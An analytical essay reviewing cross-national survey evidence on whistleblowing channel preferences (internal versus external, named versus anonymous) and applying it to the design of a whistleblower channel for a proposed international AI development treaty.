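# Cultural preferences for internal, anonymous or external reporting channels, and the design of an AI treaty channel

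## Reporting channels and the proposed AI treaty channel

Whistleblowing is the disclosure of wrongdoing in an organisation, by a current or former member, to someone who may be able to stop it. The management researchers Janet Near and Marcia Miceli framed this definition in the 1980s. It covers both an engineer who tells her manager about a falsified safety test and one who sends the test results to a newspaper. The two engineers use different channels, and surveys suggest that people in different countries prefer different channels.

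That finding has a new use now that researchers have proposed international agreements to limit AI development. Several proposals rely on insiders, people whose work gives them knowledge of an AI project (lab employees, contractors, officials), to report breaches. Such an agreement would need a treaty channel, a route for these reports, and insiders in rival states would have to be willing to use it.

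Anyone who reports wrongdoing makes three choices. The first is whether to report internally, to someone in the organisation who can stop the wrongdoing, or externally, to an outside body such as a regulator, an international organisation or the press. The second is whether to make a named report, using a real name, or an anonymous one, where nobody, including the receiver, knows who the reporter is. The third is whether to use a formal route, meaning a procedure set up to take reports, or an informal one, such as a quiet word with a colleague. Together these choices give eight possible routes, and Heungsik Park and colleagues based their survey of South Korea, Turkey and Britain on this scheme.

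| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal, named | Signed complaint to the compliance office | Conversation with a trusted senior colleague |
| Internal, anonymous | Unsigned entry on the company hotline | Unsigned note on a director's desk |
| External, named | Signed statement to a regulator | On-the-record talk with a journalist |
| External, anonymous | Message through a regulator's anonymous web form | Documents sent to a journalist from an untraceable account |

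The scheme omits confidential reporting, a middle case that is important in practice. Here the receiver knows who the reporter is but keeps it secret. As with an anonymous report, her colleagues do not learn who she is, but her safety depends on the receiver's honesty and security rather than on technology and how much the report reveals about her. The receiver can also check her credentials and ask follow-up questions. A survey based on the eight routes cannot show how many people who ask for anonymity would accept confidentiality.

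### Why AI agreements need insiders

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the race to AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations), monitors every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, and restricts research into better AI algorithms.

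A data centre with 10,000 or more H100s is easy to detect because it has its own electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can pick up. But a single H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an American home, so a cluster at the draft's limit of 16 uses only about as much power as 16 homes. Scher and colleagues rated the methods by which states could check on each other at different cluster sizes. They rate satellites and power monitoring as very useful only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Mandatory reporting, supply-chain tracking and whistleblower programmes keep that top rating down to 16 chips. Mandatory reporting, however, depends on the honesty of the state under suspicion. Sales records miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already moved between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The ratings are the drafters' own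 judgement, but a high rating for whistleblower programmes makes sense when a state is actively hiding something.

Research is harder to detect than training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, relies on an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 (from Meta) and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s cost around $250,000 at 2025 prices, and Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. He also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, and that the larger tests needed to find out are easier to detect, which limits how far a hidden lab could get.

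Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They expect even a carefully compartmentalised covert state project to involve many people, any of whom might worry about what they are building. They add that the mere possibility of a report deters cheating.

Insiders may not always be available to report a project, for two reasons. First, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists secrecy and a small organisation as countermeasures. Second, Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and a project that runs mostly on copies of a model has fewer people who could report it. This seems to me a reason to design the channel for technicians, suppliers and officials as much as for researchers.

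### Channels in the proposed agreements

Wasil and colleagues class whistleblowers among "national technical means", methods a state can use without the suspected state's consent. The label fits whistleblowers less well than satellites, because whistleblowers live in the suspected state and bear the risk of reporting. To encourage reporting, they recommend legal protection, money for verified information, secure anonymous channels, legal and job support, and cooperation on protecting reporters across borders. They warn that a determined state could block its employees from contacting anyone, physically or digitally, and suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy.

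In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call for asylum guarantees and for channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. They judge that governments could have whistleblower programmes ready in under a year because they need no new technology. That looks realistic for making a legal promise and staffing an office, but optimistic for building a channel that can withstand surveillance by a capable security service.

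Article X of the 2025 draft goes furthest. It requires the Coalition Technical Body, which would check compliance, to run channels that are "secure, confidential, and, optionally anonymous", so insiders can choose between confidential and anonymous reporting. Each member state also sets up a domestic channel that connects to the body's system.

The draft protects anyone who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, as well as their family members and close associates. It forbids retaliation, meaning any harm done to a person because they reported. Its examples include demotion, blacklisting, visa cancellation, imprisonment and violence. Non-disclosure agreements have no force against a protected report. Member states offer asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents and safe transit. It is a breach of the agreement for a state to mistreat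 a whistleblower or for anyone to leak a protected identity. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, can respond with extra monitoring, a demand for hardware or a call for sanctions.

Scher and colleagues wrote these clauses to fill a gap in nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency's system encourages reporting but does not protect informants from their own governments. For asylum, they point to American laws that admitted up to a hundred defectors a year from 1949 and up to 750 Soviet and Baltic weapons scientists from 1992. These precedents are awkward because they involve one state welcoming people from a rival, and an insider who reports a treaty breach may badly want to avoid looking like a defector. The drafters do recognize this problem with financial rewards, which they left out, noting that states might regard them as paying citizens to betray their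 own country. They also suggest that leaders describe reporting hidden chips as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

Two other provisions weaken the protections. Paragraph 4 of the same article requires the treaty body to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, this means that an engineer in Shanghai or San Francisco who reports a hidden cluster to the treaty body is also reporting it to their own government. The duty to protect identities may limit what is shared, but the draft does not specify which clause prevails, and even a report without a name can reveal its author when only a dozen people know about the cluster. The second provision requires consensus in the Executive Council for a short-notice inspection. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either government could veto an inspection prompted by one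 of its own insiders.

Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on research. Eight are aimed at covert projects, and whistleblowers rank first among these, based on an informal weighing of advantages and drawbacks. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding such projects, and considers whistleblowing one of the easier mechanisms to set up and one of the hardest to abuse. The 2025 drafters hesitated over rewards, but he recommends strong incentives modelled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues cite the same programme, including a 2016 case in which three insiders at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after a $415 million settlement.

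The analogy is weaker than these sums suggest, because the Commission's typical informant reports a company to a government regulator, while a treaty informant may have to report her own government to a foreign body. There may also be no fine from which to pay her a share.

The whistleblower clauses of the 2025 draft, the commentary on them, the 2026 catalogue and the whistleblower entries in the two 2024 papers do not discuss whether insiders in different countries would use a channel differently. They allow for differences between states, which may watch, block or punish insiders, but treat insiders as the same everywhere. The draft's domestic channels leave room for local variation, but without guidance on what should vary.

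### The US–China arrangements in December 2026

As of December 2026, no agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted exists. The closest arrangements are a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents, which Presidents Trump and Xi arranged in Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments describing them in almost the same words, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

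The incident channel lets either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements up to 17 November did not specify who would staff it, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a speech a week earlier in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods for testing models.

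Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Their next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

These arrangements all link governments. The incident channel carries only what a government chooses to disclose about its own models, and a government hiding a breach has no reason to use it. Insiders have no access to it. The staged plan attached to Scher and colleagues' draft introduces secure links between officials in the second stage and the full agreement, including whistleblower protections, only in the fourth.

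### The insider a designer must picture

The hardest user to serve is an insider reporting a secret violation by the signatory state where she lives. She might be a researcher who has noticed a training run over the limit, or a contractor who installed cooling in an undeclared building. She may work inside a military facility, where Scher and colleagues expect foreign intelligence gathering to be hardest. Few people know what she knows. Her family lives within reach of the government she would be reporting, and the body receiving her report answers in part to a rival power.

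Her employer probably monitors her devices, and some of Scher's other mechanisms would increase that surveillance. For high-risk researchers at declared organisations, they include monitoring software on work devices and secured workplaces without personal phones. Such measures make it harder to do secret research, but also to contact an inspector unobserved.

Whether she would rather go to someone inside her organisation first, and whether she would give her name to anyone, may depend partly on where she grew up. A designer who wants to take that into account has six matters to settle, roughly in this order:

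1. **How much weight to give surveys.** They record stated preference, what people say they would do or approve of, which may differ from what they do.
2. **Whether a preference comes from culture or from fear.** Cultural orientation is a person's measured leaning towards individual or group goals, and towards equality or hierarchy. An insider who avoids outside bodies because she thinks outside reporting disloyal needs something different from one who expects to lose her job.
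3. **Whether people report to foreign or international bodies at all.** If few do, the treaty body should not be the only door.
4. **Who receives the report.** The candidates include the treaty body and an agency in the home state, and the choice includes who gets copies.
5. **What the rules on identity are.** The designer has to decide between named, confidential and anonymous reporting, or offer several, and fix who may ever learn a name.
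6. **What to vary by country, and how to test it.** A channel that nobody uses looks, from the outside, much like a treaty that nobody breaks.

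## Which channels employees in different countries say they prefer

Researchers can rarely observe someone reporting wrongdoing, so most use questionnaires that describe a case of misconduct and ask people what they would do about it, or what they think of an employee who reports it in a particular way. Oelrich (2021) notes in *Intention without action* that most empirical studies measure the intention to report. Respondents risk nothing by stating a preference, whereas an insider who reports a secret AI project may lose her job or her freedom.

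### A tax-evasion story in three countries

In 2006, Park, Blenkinsopp and colleagues presented one story to 759 social-science undergraduates: 284 in South Korea, 230 in Turkey and 245 in the UK (*Cultural orientation and attitudes towards different forms of whistleblowing*, 2008). Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher who ranked countries on values such as individualism, scored South Korea as highly collectivist, the UK as highly individualist and Turkey as somewhere in between.

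In the story, a man who has worked for a company for five years discovers by chance that its sales department has evaded tax by manipulating accounts and receipts. The students rated 14 ways he might report it, from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 5 (strongly approve), and Park and colleagues averaged the answers into six scores. The internal score covers telling a supervisor, upper management or another appropriate person at work. The external score covers telling outside authorities, giving information to outside agencies and informing the public. The other four scores cover anonymous, named, formal and informal reporting. The researchers counted a report under an assumed name as anonymous.

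| Average approval (1–5) | South Korea | Turkey | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 3.49 | 3.69 | 3.97 |
| External | 2.53 | 2.85 | 2.38 |
| Anonymous | 3.23 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| Named | 2.66 | 2.94 | 2.87 |
| Formal | 3.64 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Informal | 3.50 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

On average, all three groups rated internal, anonymous and formal reporting above external, named and informal reporting, but by very different margins. The British students had the strongest preference for internal reporting, which led external reporting by 1.59 points in the UK, 0.96 in South Korea and 0.84 in Turkey. The Koreans had the strongest preference for anonymous reporting, which led named reporting by 0.57 points in South Korea, 0.12 in the UK and 0.04 in Turkey. Only the British had much preference for formal channels, which led informal ones by 0.60 points in the UK, 0.14 in South Korea and 0.07 in Turkey.

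The neutral point of the scale is 3. External reporting scored below 3 in every country, so the average student mildly disapproved of the man reporting externally, even over a crime against the tax authorities. Anonymous reporting scored above 3 only in South Korea. British and Turkish students were neutral about anonymous reporting and slightly disapproved of named reporting.

### How much the students disagreed with each other

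The standard deviation, which measures how much students in the same country differed, was between 0.78 and 1.16 on the five-point scale for all of these scores. Most of the leads, including the one of 0.57, are therefore smaller than the typical difference between two students in the same country.

Every student rated both options, so we can compare them using the difference between each student's two ratings. The standard deviation of that difference is √(s₁² + s₂² − 2·r·s₁·s₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two ratings and r is the correlation between them. For anonymous and named reporting, r was −0.41 across the whole sample, so students who approved of one tended to disapprove of the other. Using that correlation for South Korea gives √(1.00² + 0.97² + 2 × 0.41 × 1.00 × 0.97), or about 1.65. Korean students rated anonymous reporting 0.57 higher on average, which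 is about a third of that standard deviation. If the differences follow a bell curve, roughly 63% of the Korean students rated anonymous reporting above named reporting and 37% did the reverse.

The same calculation for the other choices gives these results:

| Lead in points, and estimated share of students who leaned that way | South Korea | Turkey | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal over external | 0.96 (80%) | 0.84 (74%) | 1.59 (92%) |
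| Anonymous over named | 0.57 (63%) | 0.04 (51%) | 0.12 (53%) |
| Formal over informal | 0.14 (54%) | 0.07 (52%) | 0.60 (67%) |

The shares are estimates. Park and colleagues published the correlations only for the three countries together, a bell curve only roughly fits a five-point scale, and the method ignores ties. But the broad pattern would hold even with a fair amount of error. In each country, about three-quarters or more of the students leaned towards internal reporting. On anonymity, the British and Turkish students split almost evenly, and given the standard errors of their leads (about 0.10 and 0.13), the true preference could be zero. Only the Korean lead clearly exceeds chance, and more than a third of Korean students leaned the other way.

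The contrast between individuals from different countries is even weaker. In a randomly chosen pair of one Korean and one British student, the Korean approves more of anonymous reporting about 57% of the time. Knowing an insider's nationality would only slightly improve a designer's guess about their view of anonymous reporting.

Park and colleagues recommend anonymous channels as particularly effective for organisations in South Korea. Their data fit this recommendation, but the students judged a fictional man's behaviour rather than saying what they would do themselves, and they rated each choice separately. The survey therefore does not show whether a student who likes both internal and anonymous reporting would, if forced to choose, sign an internal complaint or send an unsigned one to an outside body. This trade-off matters most for a treaty channel because such a channel is external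 by design.

### Cultural orientation as an explanation

Differences between countries need not come from culture. Park and colleagues tested the cultural explanation by measuring each student's own orientation, using a scheme by the psychologists Harry Triandis and Michele Gelfand. It combines the two leanings, towards individual or group goals and towards equality or hierarchy, into four types:

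- **Horizontal individualism:** self-reliance among equals ("I rely on myself most of the time").
- **Vertical individualism:** competition for rank ("It annoys me when other people perform better than I do").
- **Horizontal collectivism:** fellowship among equals ("To me, pleasure is spending time with others").
- **Vertical collectivism:** duty to the group and its seniors ("It is my duty to take care of my family").

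Park and colleagues began with a questionnaire of 24 statements and dropped 14 that fitted their intended type poorly, which left two or three per type. All three remaining statements on vertical collectivism concern family. A student who would sacrifice a great deal for her parents may feel no such duty towards an employer or a government, so the scale is a poor measure of the loyalty a treaty informant would have to break.

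The countries did not differ in the way Hofstede's scores would suggest. South Korean students scored much higher than the others on vertical individualism (3.68, against 2.97 in the UK and 2.85 in Turkey). On horizontal collectivism, British students (3.64) scored close to the Koreans (3.73), and Turkish students scored lowest.

Park and colleagues then estimated how strongly each of the four orientations predicted approval of each of the six kinds of reporting, separately in each of the three countries. Of the 72 possible links, 21 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce three or four, so some of the links are probably real. But only four exceeded 0.3, a common threshold for a moderate effect. The strongest (0.44) was in Turkey, where students with a greater sense of family duty approved more of anonymous reporting. In South Korea, where anonymity mattered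 most, the four orientations together accounted for only about 1% of the variation in approval of anonymous reporting.

The direction of some effects also varied by country. Self-reliant students approved less of named reporting in the UK (−0.23) but more in Turkey (0.30). Students who valued fellowship approved less of external reporting in Turkey (−0.21) but more in South Korea (0.18). A designer who knew only that an AI lab's staff were self-reliant egalitarians would not know whether to expect named or anonymous reports.

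Park and colleagues conclude that nationality had a much larger effect than cultural orientation, and that differences in law, the labour market or the economy may explain some of nationality's effect. But their scales had low internal consistency (0.51 to 0.72, where researchers usually want at least 0.7), which weakens measured links and could hide a real cultural effect. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using these orientation scores to choose a channel than against the idea that culture matters.

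Other research supports caution about national averages. *The influence of construal of self on internal auditors' judgments on whistle‐blowing* (Zheng, Patel and Evans, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of 32 countries in which more than 80% of the differences in work-related values lay within countries. The paper's own survey found such a difference among Chinese internal auditors. Those who defined themselves through their relationships accepted whistleblowing less, and were less likely to do it, than those who saw themselves as independent.

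### Four samples from one country

Several teams have surveyed Turkish respondents with similar questions, which makes Turkey a good place to check how stable a national preference is. Nayır and Herzig (2012), in *Value Orientations as Determinants of Preference for External and Anonymous Whistleblowing*, studied the private sector and found that people's values predicted which reporting channel they would choose. Respondents were generally reluctant to report wrongdoing to outsiders and, if they did, wanted as much anonymity as possible.

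*Influence of Ethical Position on Whistleblowing Behaviour* (Nayır, Rehg and Asa, 2016) compared 327 managers in private firms, surveyed in 2009, with 405 public officials, surveyed in 2010. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about their own behaviour, such as "I would report the wrongdoing to the appropriate persons within the workplace". Their answers are closer to an insider's decision than approval of a fictional man is. The surveys included no items on named reporting, so they measured how willing people were to report anonymously but not whether they preferred this to giving their names.

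Wozir and Yurtkoru (2017), in *Organizational culture and intentions towards types of whistleblowing*, surveyed 254 employees of 20 organisations in Istanbul in 2016. They set the tax-evasion story in the respondent's own company and again asked what people thought of a colleague who reported it. The answers measure approval, although the title refers to intentions.

| Turkish sample | Internal | External | Anonymous | Named |
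|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2006 | 3.69 | 2.85 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Private-sector managers, 2009 | 3.63 | 2.38 | 2.61 | – |
| Public officials, 2010 | 3.41 | 2.00 | 2.16 | – |
| Istanbul employees, 2016 | 3.87 | 2.77 | 3.27 | 2.75 |

Internal reporting scored between 0.84 and 1.41 points higher than external reporting in all four samples. The scores for anonymity were much less consistent. The average for the Istanbul employees was 1.11 points above that for the public officials, more than four times the gap between the highest and lowest countries in the student survey. Anonymous reporting scored 0.04 points higher than named reporting among the students and 0.52 points higher among the Istanbul employees, who look almost as attached to anonymity as the Korean students.

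This could be because the surveys span a decade or because their wording differs. People may approve of a colleague who hides his name but be less ready to say they would hide their own. It could also be because employees have jobs to lose, unlike most students. If so, the student survey probably also understates how much employees in South Korea and Britain want anonymity. Whatever the reason, the label "Turkish employees do not mind giving their names" would have fit one sample but not another.

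In the survey of Turkish managers and officials, those more willing to report externally also tended to be more willing to report anonymously. The correlation was 0.55, compared with only 0.14 among the students in the three-country survey. An external channel that requires names might therefore deter the people most willing to use it. The evidence for this comes from one country, and the questions did not include confidential reporting as a middle option.

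The officials scored lower than the managers on all three kinds of reporting, so they seem less willing to report in general. Nayır and colleagues suspect that part of the reason is a 1965 law that bars Turkish public employees from making statements to the press without permission. As they had expected, personal ethics also mattered. Idealists, who believe that one can always avoid harming others, were more willing to report internally and less willing to report externally or anonymously. Relativists, who doubt that universal moral rules exist, leaned towards external and anonymous reporting. Together with sector and gender, these outlooks accounted for between 8% and 14% of the variation in answers, which is modest, though for anonymity it is considerably more than cultural orientation accounted for among the Korean students.

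### Ethiopia and the type of workplace

The other half of Wozir and Yurtkoru's survey covered about 275 employees in Addis Ababa. They gave internal reporting an average of 3.31 and external reporting 3.13, a gap of 0.18, compared with 1.10 in Istanbul. They approved of anonymous reporting (3.39) more than named reporting (3.10). Respondents in both cities rated formal reporting highest and informal reporting lowest. The two cities differed significantly on five of the six scores. The exception was anonymous reporting, which averaged 3.27 in Istanbul.

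Wozir and Yurtkoru also asked respondents to describe their workplaces, using a standard scheme that includes "clan" organisations, which resemble extended families, and "hierarchy" organisations, which run on rules and lines of authority. In both countries, employees in clan-like workplaces approved more of internal reporting (0.30 in Ethiopia, 0.14 in Turkey). Employees in hierarchical workplaces approved less of it (−0.16 and −0.15) and more of external reporting. These effects are about as weak as those for cultural orientation, but their direction is the same in both countries.

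This may be useful for a designer, since the type of workplace is easier to observe than the values of its staff. Staff preferences could differ more between a start-up where researchers know the founders and a military institute with a chain of command than between two start-ups in different countries. This is an extrapolation from offices in Istanbul and Addis Ababa, and it assumes that the workplace shapes the preference, which a single survey cannot establish. For example, people who dislike reporting to their bosses may be more likely to describe their workplace as hierarchical.

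Nayır and colleagues also summarise a comparison of Iranian and Turkish students. Both groups favoured internal reporting, but the Iranians preferred to report informally and the Turks formally. This is one of the few findings in this literature of a preference for informal routes, and a single student survey is weak evidence for it.

### Poland and Latvia, India and the United States

*The Role of National Culture in Shaping Perceptions of Internal Whistleblowing* (Świątek-Barylska and Braila, 2024) compares Poland and Latvia. On Hofstede's scales, Poland scores higher on acceptance of unequal power (68 to 44) and discomfort with uncertainty (93 to 63), and lower on individualism (47 to 70). Given these scores, earlier research suggests that Polish employees would be more wary of whistleblowing than Latvian employees.

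In one study, 97 professionals in Poland and 63 in Latvia responded to three scenarios, which differed in the danger to the public, the personal cost of reporting, the employee's involvement and the likelihood of confrontation with managers. On a five-point index of attitudes to internal whistleblowing, the median was 4.5 in Poland and 4.42 in Latvia. If anything, the Poles were more positive, with 24.7% of them in the top band against 9.4% of the Latvians. Respondents' preferred channel varied by scenario and did not depend on nationality.

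The samples, of 97 and 63 people, were small and made up of people who were easy to reach. A survey of that size would miss a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, about the size of the Korean–British difference on anonymity, roughly two times in three. So the two countries in this survey could differ modestly despite their similar results. Świątek-Barylska and Braila suggest that a shared history under Soviet influence might explain the similarity.

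The effect of the scenario may be the more important result. Respondents approved most strongly of reporting when the wrongdoing risked a building disaster and when reporting was part of the person's job. The surveys by Park and colleagues and by Wozir and Yurtkoru, which compared the most routes, both use a single tax-evasion story. A hidden training run could do much more harm than tax evasion, and the state, which is the victim of tax evasion, may be the offender. If the scenario can change which channel Polish and Latvian office workers prefer, answers about tax evasion are a weak guide to what people would do about a treaty breach.

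Brody, Gupta and Turner (2020), in *The influence of country of origin and espoused national culture on whistleblowing*, surveyed 432 accounting students in India and the United States. The students read a case about misconduct by an immediate supervisor and rated how responsible they felt for reporting it to each of three people at different levels of the company. Brody and colleagues measured each student's masculinity, collectivism and discomfort with uncertainty because they object to giving everyone in a country the same score. Both country and personal values influenced whom the students would tell.

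Of these surveys, this one gives the best support for a cultural effect on the choice of recipient, because it separates the student's country from her values. All three recipients were inside the company, so the survey does not help with the choice between an employer and a treaty organisation. It does suggest that insiders in different countries may approach different people first, which matters for any domestic channel that expects them to start with a superior.

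### China, Taiwan, Russia, the United States and Japan

*A Comparative Study of the Whistleblowing Activities* (Clark, Wang and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 1,541 working adults in China, Taiwan, Russia and the United States. This survey comes closest to covering the states that would matter most in an AI agreement. Americans were the most inclined to report wrongdoing and feared retaliation least. The wrongdoer's position mattered more to Chinese, Taiwanese and American respondents than to Russians. *Guanxi*, the Chinese term for personal relationships and networks, had a greater effect on Chinese and Taiwanese respondents than on Americans and Russians.

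Clark and colleagues measured whether people would report and what would influence them, but did not compare channels. Their result on *guanxi* therefore does not show which channel Chinese insiders prefer. An insider might rather approach a trusted acquaintance than a hotline, but someone with close ties at work might just as plausibly prefer to report to a stranger.

*A Comparative Study of the Propensity of Whistle-Blowing* (Hwang, Chen and colleagues, 2014) had reported the same two main findings for China, Taiwan and the United States. Americans were more willing to report, and *guanxi* played a greater role in the Chinese-speaking samples. The two papers share an author, Blair Staley, and use questionnaires that the researchers developed themselves, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent teams would be. In the 2014 study, the amount of money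 at stake and the harm to companies and society also influenced Chinese and Taiwanese respondents more than Americans. *Confucian culture and whistle-blowing by professional accountants* (Hwang, Staley and colleagues, 2008), a survey of accounting and auditing professionals, found that most respondents in a Chinese cultural society considered a general sense of morality the strongest encouragement to report.

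If these answers carry over to AI, publicity for the channel in China might work better by explaining what a breach could lead to than by promising money. This would fit Scher and colleagues' suggestion that leaders present reporting hidden chips as a humanitarian duty.

Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency (2018) asked the 1,710 workers in its survey who said they would report wrongdoing, whether to their employer, a government agency or another outside body, if they would give their names. About two-thirds (67.5%) would report anonymously, and 66.9% of these gave fear of unfavourable treatment as a reason. The share who would report anonymously is close to the estimated 63% of Korean students who leaned towards anonymity. The Japanese survey has the advantage of asking workers about their own reports, but the 67.5% figure leaves out everyone who would not report at all, some of whom might have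 done so if they had trusted the channel.

### Findings that recur and findings that rest on one survey

| Countries | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Turkey, UK (Park and colleagues) | 759 students | Approval of a man's route for reporting tax evasion | Internal ahead everywhere; anonymous clearly ahead only in South Korea |
| Turkey (Nayır and Herzig) | Private sector | Links between values and preferred route | Reluctance to go outside; strong wish for anonymity when doing so |
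| Turkey (Nayır and colleagues) | 327 managers, 405 officials | Own willingness to report by each route | Internal far ahead; officials less willing on every route |
| Ethiopia, Turkey (Wozir and Yurtkoru) | 528 employees | Approval of a colleague's route for reporting tax evasion | Formal ahead in both; internal ahead by 1.10 in Turkey and 0.18 in Ethiopia |
| Poland, Latvia (Świątek-Barylska and Braila) | 160 professionals | Attitudes to internal reporting in three scenarios | Little difference by country; preferred channel varied with the scenario |
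| India, US (Brody and colleagues) | 432 accounting students | Felt responsibility to tell three people in the company | Country and personal values both influenced whom to tell |
| China, Taiwan, Russia, US (Clark and colleagues) | 1,541 working adults | Readiness to report and influences on it | Americans readiest; *guanxi* mattered more in China and Taiwan |
| Japan (Consumer Affairs Agency) | 1,710 workers who would report | Whether they would give their names | 67.5% would report anonymously |

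The most reliable finding is that people prefer internal to external reporting. This preference appears in all seven groups that rated both, from British students to Ethiopian employees, although the difference among the Ethiopian employees is small enough to be doubtful. This suggests that most insiders would regard a treaty body as a second choice, to use when the people they would normally tell cannot or will not act. This may be common in a secret state project, where the insider's superiors often know about the breach because they ordered it. None of these surveys measured how many people would then report externally and how many would say nothing.

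A preference for anonymity appears in several places, but its size is uncertain. It is clear among Korean students, Istanbul employees and Japanese workers, smaller in Ethiopia, and absent among British and Turkish students. A single 2006 survey of students is the basis for two findings: that Koreans want anonymity more than Britons do, and that the same orientation can have opposite effects in different countries. The evidence linking external reporting to anonymity comes mainly from the Turkish managers and officials, and the evidence on hierarchical workplaces comes from one survey in two cities. The finding that Americans are more willing to report comes from two papers by overlapping teams.

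The evidence is thinnest for the countries that matter most to an AI agreement. No survey in the table asked Chinese and American respondents to choose between internal and external reporting, or between named and anonymous reporting, on the same scale. For the UK and South Korea, the evidence on channels comes from students who are now about 40. Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced AI chips, appears only in surveys of general readiness to report. The table's Indian respondents are accounting students, and *Whistleblowing in India* (Brody, Gupta and White, 2020) adds 263 more, along with 268 professionals. France, Germany, Canada and Israel do not appear. The wider research is similarly unbalanced. Of the 80 whistleblowing studies that Zheng and colleagues counted in leading accounting journals, 67 came from English-speaking Western countries, three from China, two from South Korea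 and one from India.

The survey respondents were students, accountants, managers and officials. None of the surveys included AI researchers, data-centre technicians or people with security clearances, and none mentioned a foreign or international body as a possible recipient of reports.

Given these gaps, the surveys support offering insiders several routes more strongly than they support giving each country its own default. If a default has to be guessed, the reasons for people's preferences also matter. Among Chinese bank employees, Yang and Xu (2020), in *The effects of retaliation on whistleblowing intentions in China banking industry*, found that fear of retaliation was the strongest predictor of external reporting, with more fearful employees more inclined to report externally. In a survey, that fear may look like a cultural preference for external channels.

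## Separating culture from fear, trust and law

The fear that Yang and Xu found behind external reporting needs a different remedy than a cultural preference does. Secrecy, money and a safe way out of the country can reduce fear, but they do little for someone who thinks reporting to outsiders is disloyal.

### What else differs between countries

Law is the most obvious alternative explanation to culture. *Taking it outside* (Oelrich and Erlebach, 2021) compares the rules in China and India. Chinese labour law provides for fines and criminal penalties against employers who retaliate. Since 2014, people who report to the state prosecutors have been able to ask for protection and a reward, and to follow the progress of their case. Accounting rules from 2008 provide for anonymous reporting, but they bind only companies listed on a domestic stock exchange. India's Whistleblowers Protection Act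 covers only the public sector. Its company law requires listed companies, and others that take public deposits or large loans, to set up a reporting system and protect those who use it, but does not specify how. An employee in Shanghai and one in Mumbai would therefore face different risks even if they held the same values.

Company size also matters. In a firm of 120 people, only a few may know about a fraud, so an unsigned report can still reveal who wrote it. About 70% of the Chinese employees in Oelrich and Erlebach's survey worked in companies with fewer than 500 staff, compared with about 25% of the Indian employees, so a raw comparison of the two countries is partly a comparison of small firms with large ones.

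Losing a job does more harm where another is hard to find. In *The Americanization of Whistleblowing?*, Uhlmann argues that whistleblowing is common in the United States and marginal in Germany partly because the two legal systems understand the relationship between employer and employee differently, and partly because they differ in how they enforce laws in general.

The risk of retaliation also varies widely between countries. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries for its latest report, *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023). Among those who had reported misconduct at work, the share who believed they had suffered retaliation ranged from 30% in Brazil to 74% in India.

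Trust is separate from fear, because someone who feels safe may still expect a report to achieve nothing. The Institute of Business Ethics surveyed over 12,000 workers in 16 countries for *Ethics at Work 2024*. Of those who had kept quiet about misconduct, 34% feared for their jobs and 34% expected no corrective action. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) describes the same two worries among employees who might go to a regulator, and adds that many do not know the regulator's programme exists. An insider who knows that the United States or China could veto an inspection has good reason to worry that a report will achieve nothing, however well the treaty protects her.

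### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

| Evidence | Expected if law, cost or trust explains the gap | Expected if culture explains it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of reporting changes within one country | Reporting changes | Reporting changes little |
| Researchers compare people with equal fear and similar employers in two countries | The gap shrinks | The gap remains |
| Researchers offer the same legal protection in two countries | People respond similarly | People respond differently |
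| Researchers survey the same countries again after a few years | Rates can move quickly | Rates move slowly |

None of these tests fully isolates the effect of culture, because culture can itself produce fear. If a country's history has taught people to despise informers, employees there may expect harsher treatment from colleagues for reporting, and they may be right. Comparing only people who are equally afraid would then remove part of the cultural effect. The tests are better at showing that the personal risks of reporting and the law matter than at showing that culture does not.

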